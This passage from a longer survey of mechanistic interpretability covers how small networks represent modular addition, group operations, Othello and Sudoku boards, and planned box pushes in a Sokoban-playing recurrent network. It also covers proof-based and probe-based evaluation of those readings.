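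Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally. They took the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's group had published and examined the neurons' pre-ReLU inputs one frequency at a time. In both networks these inputs formed a flat disc, the shape one gets by adding two points on a circle. They found the same disc across hundreds of networks they trained themselves. A torus appeared only in a design that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them.

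This is good evidence that ordinary attention does less multiplying than in the Clock account, but the two networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores for correct answers depend much more on the distance between the two inputs when attention is constant. The question isn't settled, and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still described the learned algorithm in terms of trigonometric identities. All of these accounts include the circles, the small set of frequencies (in networks with trained embeddings) and a final score that peaks at a + b.

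### Other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every combination can be undone. The rotations and reflections of a polygon form another group, as do the ways of reordering five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use one method for all groups. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. In this method, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), so the method reduces to the Clock.

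The formula explained 95% to 98% of the variance in the logits for addition modulo 113. It explained only 46% to 68% for the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon, and 59% in one network trained on reorderings of five objects. In those last two cases, the same representations explained over 98% of the variance in the embeddings, so a researcher who looked only at the embeddings would have been much too confident about the rest of the network.

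Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects. They too noticed that the activations were concentrated on particular representations, but they concluded that the networks sort reorderings into cosets, such as all those that put the same object first. They advise treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until someone has tested it thoroughly. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts describe individual neurons' weights correctly but, as with modular addition, are imprecise about how the neurons combine.

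### Turning a reading into a proof

Most of the evidence so far is variance explained and losses after ablation, and two incompatible readings can both do well on these measures. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed the stricter test of using the reading to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Each proof combines a program that takes the weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The program uses the worst case for anything the reading leaves unexplained.

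Their task was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 transformers with a single attention head and no feed-forward block, which reached an average accuracy of 99.92%. The token-to-token tables were easy to read. The attention score rises by about 1.24 when the number attended to increases by one, which multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The score hardly depends on which number is attending. Even if the other three numbers are each one below the largest, the largest gets about 53% of the attention. The OV table has its largest entries on the diagonal for all but the smallest numbers, so the head mostly copies what it attends to.

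The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this reading to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its attention, copying and direct paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid going through combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second strategy relies on a property of this architecture. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on the original input. This cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third strategy cuts computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee far more, and several other proofs that needed similar computation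 guaranteed only about 30%. For some of the short proofs, the guarantee was higher in networks whose attention table was closer to the simple pattern in the reading, so the strength of a guarantee also indicates how accurate the reading is.

The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. The attention table is close to a single pattern, with its largest singular value about 620 times the next. But when the researchers simplified each matrix behind the table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound for the table was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and if so, the difficulty will get worse with every layer.

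These networks had no feed-forward block, so Yip and colleagues analyzed that block in networks that add modulo 59. The gaps between the neurons' phases determine how far the sum over neurons can differ from the integral, and these gaps can be calculated from the weights. This let them bound the error in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running every pair of numbers. The bound is strong enough to be informative, but it covers only the output of the feed-forward block, not the accuracy of the whole network. Wu and colleagues wrote a similar checker for 100 networks trained on reorderings of five objects. It took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every input took 2.20 seconds. When they inspected the networks, however, they found that their explanation didn't fit some of them.

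*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging mechanistic explanations in general, because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. The networks studied this way have so far been tiny.

### Is a circle of numbers a world model?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the circle as a principle that the network discovered. The network did more than store answers, since it was trained on only 30% of the pairs and got nearly all the others right. That alone doesn't show that the circle is a model of a world, and the circle only partly meets Li and colleagues' conditions for one.

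The position of a + b on a circle meets their requirement that a model be learned, because no linear function of the two one-hot inputs can compute it. It doesn't meet their requirement that a model be emergent, because a simple function, the sum of the logits weighted by cos(wc) and sin(wc), recovers the position from the output. The causal evidence is strong, since removing the ten directions destroys performance. However, the ablations above delete or replace parts of the calculation and don't test whether moving a point to another position changes the answer to match.

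The case for a transition model is stronger. If a is the hour on a clock and b is the number of hours that pass, then a is a state, b is an action, and the network computes the next state. It uses a general rule, which is to rotate by an angle that depends on b. Much of that rule can be read from the weights, whereas Hinton had only indirect evidence for such a rule.

But the rule would apply equally well to any ring of 113 places, and nothing in the training data connects it to a particular one. Even the order of the places is hard to see on a single circle. At frequency 14, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, while 1 is about 45 degrees away. The network represents what adding does, and the closeness of numbers has no special role in that. The network also didn't have to infer a hidden state from partial evidence, because each input contains both numbers. "The structure of the task" is therefore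 the more accurate description of what Nanda and colleagues recovered.

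## The board and the rules inside Othello-GPT

Unlike the addition network, a network given only the moves of a board game has to work out the position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of moves from Othello, a two-player game on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs (along a row, column or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. If part of a row reads empty, white, white, black, then black can play in the empty square and turn both white discs black. A disc can change colour many times, so working out its current colour may require the whole list of moves.

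The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, so learning which moves are legal would improve its predictions, but learning which are good would not. On unseen games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on about 110,000 championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%.

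Memorised games can't explain Othello-GPT's low error rate. Othello has four possible first moves, and the researchers trained another copy of the model without the games that began with one particular move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but their error stayed above 25% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

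The problem came from labelling discs as black or white. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed neurons that responded to one arrangement of colours on black's turn and to the reverse on white's turn. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and a legal move for black becomes a legal move for white if every disc changes colour. It would therefore be natural for the network to record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

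The original labels hid this because a disc's colour is the product of two quantities, which a linear probe can add but can't multiply. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then sp, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A black disc that stays black gives s = 1, −1, 1, −1 on successive moves, so s alone is almost useless for predicting its colour. A nonlinear probe can multiply s and p, and Nanda suspects that Li's probes had learned to do this.

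Other networks trained on Othello also contain information about the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head can play Othello and contains linear information about the board, though deeper models generally contain more of this information in their later layers.

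### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's prediction for that square changed. They had to repeat the edit at successive layers, because a later layer can restore the old board from information the edit didn't touch. Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single addition at each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream.

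Both methods can be scored on 1,000 test positions. If the edited board has N legal moves, the score is the number of illegal moves among the network's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors with gradient descent | Errors with addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

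After the edits, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced that board. The network also seems to store the board only once. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, the same as guessing among three states.

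Othello-GPT therefore meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model more clearly than the addition network does. The owner of a square isn't a linear function of the moves, so the network had to learn it. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so occupancy doesn't count. The legal moves alone don't determine the whole board, and the edits show that the output depends on the network's representation of the board. But all of this evidence comes from activations rather than weights.

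### Reading a neuron's weights as a rule

Once a probe has found directions for the squares, we can interpret individual neurons from their weights. Let w be a neuron's input weights and d the direction for "E2 is mine". Then w·d is how much the neuron's input rises when the residual stream moves one unit along d. If v is the neuron's output vector and u is the unembedding vector for a move, v·u is how much the neuron's firing directly raises that move's logit, apart from the rescaling before the unembedding. Neither calculation requires running the network, although finding d did.

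Nanda tried this on neuron 1393 in layer 5, counting layers from 0. In his notation the letter is the row and the digit is the column, also counted from 0, so C0, D1 and E2 are neighbours on a diagonal. The neuron's input weights matched the directions for C0 empty, D1 theirs and E2 mine. This pattern makes C0 a legal move, because a disc there would trap the one on D1.

A single neuron can test for all three conditions at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition adds 1 to the neuron's input when it holds and that the bias is −2.5. With all three conditions met, the input is 0.5 and the neuron fires. If E2 is empty, the input is −0.5, and the nonlinearity lets almost nothing through. (Othello-GPT uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that can also give slightly negative outputs.)

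The output weights only partly fit this interpretation. They raise the logit of C0 a lot, as expected, but they also slightly raise the logit of D1, which is occupied whenever the pattern is present. The board directions account for 64% of the neuron's input weights, so the neuron may also depend on conditions nobody has identified. Nanda also compared the neuron's activations on boards with and without the pattern. Nearly all the high activations came from boards with the pattern, but some boards with the pattern gave negative activations. "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine" therefore seems necessary for this neuron to fire strongly, but not sufficient.

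Another of Nanda's examples shows how a probe direction can mislead. The output weights of several layer 4 neurons matched the direction for "this square is empty", but they matched the unembedding vectors for moves to those squares even better, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. The two directions overlapped because only empty squares can be legal moves, so the neurons may have been raising those moves' logits rather than working out which squares were empty. It would be odd for the network to work that out so late, since a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there.

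A direction for empty squares can also be derived from the weights, without training a probe. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each move's embedding by the value and output matrices of the attention heads in the first layer. The product is the vector that a head adds to later positions when it attends to that move. Its cosine similarity with the probe's "empty" direction averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares. The sign is negative because a square that has been played on is no longer empty. A probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% after it, which confirms that this step happens early. The researchers didn't derive directions for "mine" and "theirs" this way. Whether a square is "mine" or "theirs" depends on the captures throughout the game, so the embedding of a single move can't determine it.

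### Rules for almost half of a layer

Going through neurons by hand is slow, so Singh and colleagues automated the search. They ran the network on 6,000 games and fitted a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation. Each path through the tree has up to four yes-or-no tests about the state of a square, the last move, or which discs that move flipped. The neuron's rule is met when all the conditions hold on at least one path that ends in a high activation. A person can then enter a pattern, such as the one on C0, D1 and E2, and get the neurons whose rules match it.

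In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. Some of the remaining neurons may also follow rules, but ones that a tree with four questions can't describe. For example, a neuron that detects a move trapping three discs has to check five squares.

These rules come from activations. Singh and colleagues checked them against the weights by comparing the squares in each rule with the probe directions that stood out in the neuron's input weights. The trees agreed with the weights better than two simpler methods did. When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activations, made the network's predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

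A finer test compared two patterns that both make the same square legal, such as a diagonal and a row. The researchers removed the neurons for one pattern and measured the effect in positions where only that pattern was present, then in positions where only the other one was. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block:

| Effect on the legal move | Its pattern's neurons removed | The other pattern's neurons removed |
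|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.76% |

The neurons are related to the patterns their rules describe, but how specific they are depends on the measure. The effect is ten times as large on the strictest threshold but less than three times as large in logits. In about two thirds of positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without the neurons linked to it. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves.

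### General procedure or bag of heuristics?

Jennifer Lin's group, whose 2024 analysis Singh and colleagues extend, called the network a "bag of heuristics". The objection is that it holds a large collection of rules for particular squares and no general procedure for playing Othello. One neuron from that analysis, in layer 1, follows this rule: if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". ("Theirs" is right for A4 itself, because the player who has just moved is now the opponent.)

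The rule covers a single line on the board, and it's sometimes wrong. Suppose B4 already belonged to the player who moved to A4, and C4 belonged to the other player. The move captures nothing along this line, so C4 keeps its owner, but the rule still pushes it towards "theirs". Other parts of the network have to outweigh the mistake. A short computer program would use the same capture rule everywhere on the board and need no such corrections.

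The objection is weaker for legal moves than for updating the board. A move is legal if at least one line of the right kind starts at that square. There are 960 such patterns for the 60 playable squares, counting every direction and every possible number of trapped discs. A layer with 2,048 neurons has room for a detector for each pattern, and a complete list of detectors would specify exactly which moves are legal. The list would be repetitive, but a network that has to check all 60 squares at once may not be able to avoid repetition.

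Updating the board is harder because a transformer can't work through the game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that computing each board from the previous one would take about as many layers as the game has moves, which can be 60. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and Nanda found the board largely complete after about five. The model has to compute every position in the game in parallel, so the earlier boards it can draw on are only partly finished. Rules that are usually right and fix one another's errors may be a sensible way to do that.

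Othello-GPT also shows signs of less local computation. It linearly encodes which discs the last move flipped, and subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those squares reduced the errors on the corresponding edited board from 1.69 to 0.49. Singh and colleagues cite Jim Maar's work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones, and say their trees can't describe these circuits. But nobody has shown that such circuits form one procedure that works across the whole board.

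Results from the end of the game give the objection some support. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30, the correct legal moves could increasingly often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may be able to use shortcuts that need only part of the board. But editing the board still worked in this half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

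The evidence fits a network that has a single representation of the board and many local rules for filling it in and using it. This representation counts as a world model in the weaker sense even if the rules are inelegant, but researchers have read only fragments of a transition model from the weights.

### Two sets of rules, one board

Training a network on two games that differ can test whether the board is separate from the rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) did this with networks the same size as Othello-GPT. In one variant, a move flips only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line. In another, a move removes trapped discs from the board, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the tokens, so the token for one square now stands for another.

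A probe trained on one game worked nearly as well for editing the other game as that game's own probe. It should have been of little use if each game had its own bag of rules and its own board.

The scrambled game is a full-size version of the ring of rooms example. The directions for its squares had almost no similarity to those for ordinary Othello (0.03), but the best rotation raised the similarity to 0.98. The 0.98 exaggerates the match, because rotations in 512 dimensions are so flexible that even random directions reach 0.68. The stronger evidence is that a single rotation, applied to the activations at any layer except the last, made a network processing ordinary Othello predict the right moves for the scrambled game.

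The network's predictions must also depend on which rules apply. Many openings are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the game that flips only the ends of lines, but they lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the feed-forward block in the fourth layer writes a signal about the squares where the two boards differ, and that one attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. Among moves that are legal in only one of the games, they measured the share of probability that went to ordinary Othello moves. Intervening on this circuit in one direction raised the share from 48% to 68%, and intervening in the other lowered it to 1%. Intervening on the next most important head in the fifth layer had no effect.

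These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the objection, that the network has only separate tricks linking moves to moves. They are weaker evidence about how it updates the board. The signal in the fourth layer is strongest for the squares where the games most often differ, which could come from a general comparison of the two rules or from many local comparisons. Chawla and colleagues used probes and interventions and didn't trace either set of rules through the weights.

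### A Sudoku network without a grid of cells

Othello's rules refer directly to the squares a player sees. In Sudoku, a player fills in cells, but the rules are about rows, columns and 3×3 boxes, each of which must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, and it completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

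Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached at most about 80% accuracy. Probes for statements such as "there is a 7 in row 3" were perfect in the middle layers for every digit in all 27 rows, columns and boxes. A solver needs these statements because a digit missing from a cell's row, column and box can go in that cell. They don't give the cell's contents, though, because a 7 can be present in all three while the cell is still empty. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate that the correct digit was already in the row, column and box, that digit's logit fell by about 25 at the fourth layer, and the network's top prediction changed in over 99% of cases.

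The representation is therefore more general than a list of cells, because one direction for "7 in row 3" applies to all nine cells in that row. In the final feed-forward block, however, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Each of the 81 cells has at least one such neuron, and ten have two.

As with Othello-GPT, the researchers found what these neurons respond to by running the network, but they read the neurons' effects from the weights. Multiplying each output vector by the unembedding, with the final rescaling included, gives an average boost of 3.00 logits to all nine digits in the neuron's cell and almost nothing to other empty cells. Because the neuron boosts all nine digits equally, it doesn't determine which one goes in the cell. Earlier layers do that, and the correct digit is ahead of the other eight in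 98.8% of cases before the final block. The neuron makes the network fill in that cell next. When the researchers took boards with two such cells and fixed the neurons for one of them at their average activation, the correct digit for that cell lost 11.4 logits, while the digit for the other cell gained 0.7.

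## The model of moves in a Sokoban network's kernels

Probes and edits show which boards Othello-GPT and the Sudoku network use, but nobody has read most of the weights that update those boards. Researchers have got further with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each level is a 10×10 grid, including a border of wall, with four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square further. Pulling isn't allowed, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A single push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to plan a route before touching a box.

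Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They deliberately built in no planning method, leaving the network to learn one through reinforcement learning. The network sees the board and chooses a move. It gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total score. "Model-free" means that the network is neither given a function that predicts the next board nor trained to predict it.

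Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, analyzed the inner workings of a DRC with about 1.3 million weights, trained on 900,000 levels. The network solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones.

### A network shaped like the board

Each of the network's three main layers has 32 channels. A channel is a grid of activations the same size as the board, with one value per square. To compute a new value for a square, a layer takes the 3×3 block of values around that square in each input channel, multiplies each block by the nine weights of a kernel, and adds up the results. The layer uses the same kernels at every square. A kernel whose only large weight is in the middle of its left column copies a pattern one square to the right.

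The three layers run three times for each move, and each run is called a tick. The third layer's output feeds back into the first at the next tick, which gives nine rounds of calculation per move. The layers also carry their values over from one move to the next. Within a layer, the kernels compute four quantities called gates, i, j, f and o, which combine as

```
c = f·c_old + i·j
h = o·tanh(c)
```

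where h is the hidden state that other kernels read and c is a second memory. Functions that squash their input into a fixed range keep i and o between −1 and 1, and f and j between 0 and 1.

Taufeeque and colleagues simplified this before reading any kernels. Fixing f at its average value reduced the network's performance by only 2.7%, and fixing the old c at the start of each move reduced it by 21%. When they fixed any of the other gates, or h, the network could not solve any levels. They therefore concentrated on i, j, o and h. The 21% loss is large enough that the simplified account must leave out something the network uses.

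### Planned moves in the channels

Two groups had already used probes to look for plans in DRC networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained their own DRC and tried to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. A linear probe that read only the 32 values at that square did far better than one that read the raw board. Giving the probe the surrounding 3×3 block of activations hardly helped, so the network seems to store each planned push at the square where it will happen. When they decoded the plan tick by tick, paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time.

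In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on the network that the 2025 paper later analyzed. Their probe for box moves was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead, and edits based on it changed where the agent pushed the boxes.

A probe mixes many channels, which makes it hard to connect to particular weights. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels one at a time. They concluded that 59 of them, which they call path channels, hold planned moves. Twenty are for box moves in a single direction, ten are for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. In a box-right channel, strong activation at a square means the agent will later push a box right from there. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, eight pass the next move to the output,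 and 21 have no label.

The researchers checked the labels by fitting a linear formula to each channel's activations. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations when the formula included future moves, and 21% when it included only the current board. These channels therefore contain much more than a copy of the input.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will go right and the second down, the short-term channels hold "right" while a long-term channel holds "down". After the first push, "down" moves into the short-term channels.

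To find out which channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers erased the memory stored in a group of channels. They replaced the group's activations with those the network would compute if the previous board were its first input.

| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

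The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both involve 37 channels. The path channels hold most of the memory that matters, though the other channels hold some too.

The researchers also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, and compared the results with edits based on the 2024 probes:

| What they edited | Success with channels | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|
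| Box moves | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent moves | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The two methods are about equally good for box moves, since their margins of error overlap. The scoring is also lenient, because an edit counts as a success if the agent can be steered to any one of the alternative moves. When averaged over the alternatives, the probes' scores were only 49.3% for box moves and 7.1% for agent moves. Editing the eight channels that pass on the next move worked about 99% of the time, as expected so close to the output.

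### How a path starts and grows

The first weights to read connect the board image to the path channels. The image passes through two 4×4 kernels and then one of the 3×3 kernels that feed a gate. There is no nonlinearity in between, so these kernels can be multiplied together, as with the token-to-token tables of a transformer, into a single 9×9 kernel that takes the colours of the squares as input. In a box-right channel, such a kernel activates squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target, which starts a path at each end.

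Other kernels extend the path. A simplified example shows how, with invented numbers and without the gates. Suppose a box is on square A of a corridor A, B, C, D, and the target is on D. The agent has to push the box right three times, from A, B and C. Let the kernel from the box-right channel to itself be

```
0     0    0
0.8   0    0
0     0    0
```

so that each square receives 0.8 times the value of its left neighbour. The box keeps the value at A equal to 1.

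| Tick | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |

At tick 4, D would receive 0.51 from C, but the target contributes −0.51, which cancels it, so the path ends where it should. Taufeeque and colleagues found such negative contributions at targets and obstacles. The kernel does the same job as the shift matrix for the four rooms in a ring. It encodes that a box the agent pushes right from A is next at B, and that the default from there is to push it right again.

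Backward extension uses the mirror image of this kernel, with 0.8 on the right. Before the agent can push a box right from C, the box has to get to C, and pushing it right from B would do that. A path that starts at the target can therefore grow towards the box and meet the half that starts at the box.

Kernels that connect channels for different directions add turns. After pushing a box right from B to C, the agent could push it down instead of right again. The kernels for turns have smaller weights than those for continuing straight. With a weight of 0.3, the box-down channel at C gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, compared with 0.64 in the box-right channel.

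Only one of these directions can be the next push from C. The short-term channels for different directions are linked by negative weights, so each lowers the others at the same square. If each loses half of the other's value, "right" falls to 0.64 − 0.12 = 0.52 and "down" falls to 0.24 − 0.32 = −0.08, so the path continues straight. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. It doesn't include the long-term channels, so they can store a later move through the same square without affecting the next move.

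A path can grow only one square each time a layer runs, so the network needs several moves' worth of computation to plan a long route. On a 20×20 level, paths spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target in the first four steps. This may explain why the network's success on medium levels rose from 76.6% to 81.3% when Taufeeque and colleagues showed it the first board for six additional steps before letting it move. With the extra steps, the decoded plans also grew longer and more accurate. The agent often walks in circles before its first push, and its plan changes 60% faster during those circles than at other times.

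### Backing out of a dead end

If a wall replaces the target at D and holds the value there at −1, the backward kernel passes 0.8 × −1 = −0.8 to C, which also receives 0.64 from B. The total is −0.16, so the push from C drops out of the plan. The inhibition subtracts half of this negative total from the value for "down", raising it from 0.24 to 0.32. The path then turns down at C before reaching the wall.

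In a longer dead end, the negative value travels back one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a 20×20 level in which the path growing from the target took a wrong branch and hit a wall. Negative activation spread back along the branch until the other route became stronger at the junction. When the researchers forced the activation near the wall to be positive, the network kept the wrong branch and its planned path went through the wall.

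They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned move had faded beside a negative square. Making that square positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also come from the competition between directions and from rules that stop boxes getting stuck. An earlier project at the same organisation, FAR AI, found a simpler version of this method in a maze-solving network and described it in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*.

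### Changing the kernels

The researchers tested the inhibiting kernels on a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right and the other right then down. Both routes appear in the activations at first. The "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do, so the first route suppresses the second within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both plans stayed active. This is direct evidence that those kernels let one plan suppress the other, although the level was built for this test.

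A second test used boards much larger than those in training. The network's output stage fits only a 10×10 grid, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that predicts the next move from the last layer. With the probe, the network solved the 20×20 dead-end level but failed on 30×30 and 40×40 versions. Its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares.

The same would happen with the invented kernel above, where the path's strength after 15 squares would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.04. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 gives 0.96, and 0.96¹⁵ is about 0.54. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the real kernels by 1.2, the paths reached further and the agent solved the 40×40 level. It also solved zigzag mazes up to 25×25, compared with 15×15 for the original network. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. In the invented example,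 1.4 would raise the weight to 1.12, so paths would get stronger the further they spread.

This supports the explanation that plans fail on large boards because they fade. It is weaker evidence about the extension kernels in particular, because the researchers scaled all the kernels that read the hidden state. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar structures. An automatic method that labels channels by how well they predict future moves found 28 to 36 planning channels in each. All four had kernels that extend paths forward and backward, and most had the pattern of inhibition between directions. In the main network, that pattern was in place after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

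### How much of a transition model this is

The title of the 2025 paper claims "a transition model and value function". *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the version at the International Conference on Learning Representations, says that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model", which is a better description. The kernels encode how a push changes a box's position on every square of the board. The negative signals add the rule that walls block movement. Another kernel copies planned pushes from a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, one square higher, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down.

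The network doesn't have a complete transition model, because it plans for each box separately and has no single representation of the board that it updates with simulated moves. It doesn't need to predict the next board, since it receives the new one after every move. Kernels that detect the agent and the boxes then delete the completed step from the plan. The weights mainly contain a rule for which pushes can follow one another. Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from how moving one box opens or closes routes for the others, and the kernels described so far don't account for this.

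The claim about a value function is weaker. The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, call it only "sort of a value function". In planning, a value function estimates how good a position or a plan is. The strength of a path's activation plays a similar role here, because it decides whether the path survives, but it doesn't measure the route's length. In one test, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with stronger activation, even though training had penalised every step. Normally the shorter route wins because it connects first. In their 2024 paper, the group looked for a separate estimate of each plan's value but didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't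 search by comparing such estimates.

The researchers haven't explained the 21 unlabelled channels, which sometimes matter and which the network seems to use more on difficult levels. They also can't say what makes the network leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

The extension kernels are also averages over many pairs of channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels between box-down channels, many showed the expected pattern but most didn't. The average might describe what the kernels do together, with their differences cancelling out, or the individual kernels might have other functions that averaging hides. Some channels represent a planned move by a negative value, and many store it up to two squares away from where it belongs, so the researchers had to run the network to find out which channels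 to group and how far to shift them before averaging. They could then read the direction of each extension from the weights.

### Why a grid helps

In Sokoban, what happens to a square on any move depends mostly on the squares next to it. Bush and colleagues chose concepts tied to single squares for this reason, and a convolutional network has this local structure built in. Apart from the channels' offsets, the left-hand weight of a kernel always refers to the square on the left. Researchers therefore don't have to find a separate direction for each of the board's 100 squares, as they did for each square of the Othello board when probing Othello-GPT. The gates also act on each channel separately, which makes the channels a privileged basis, as a ReLU does for neurons.

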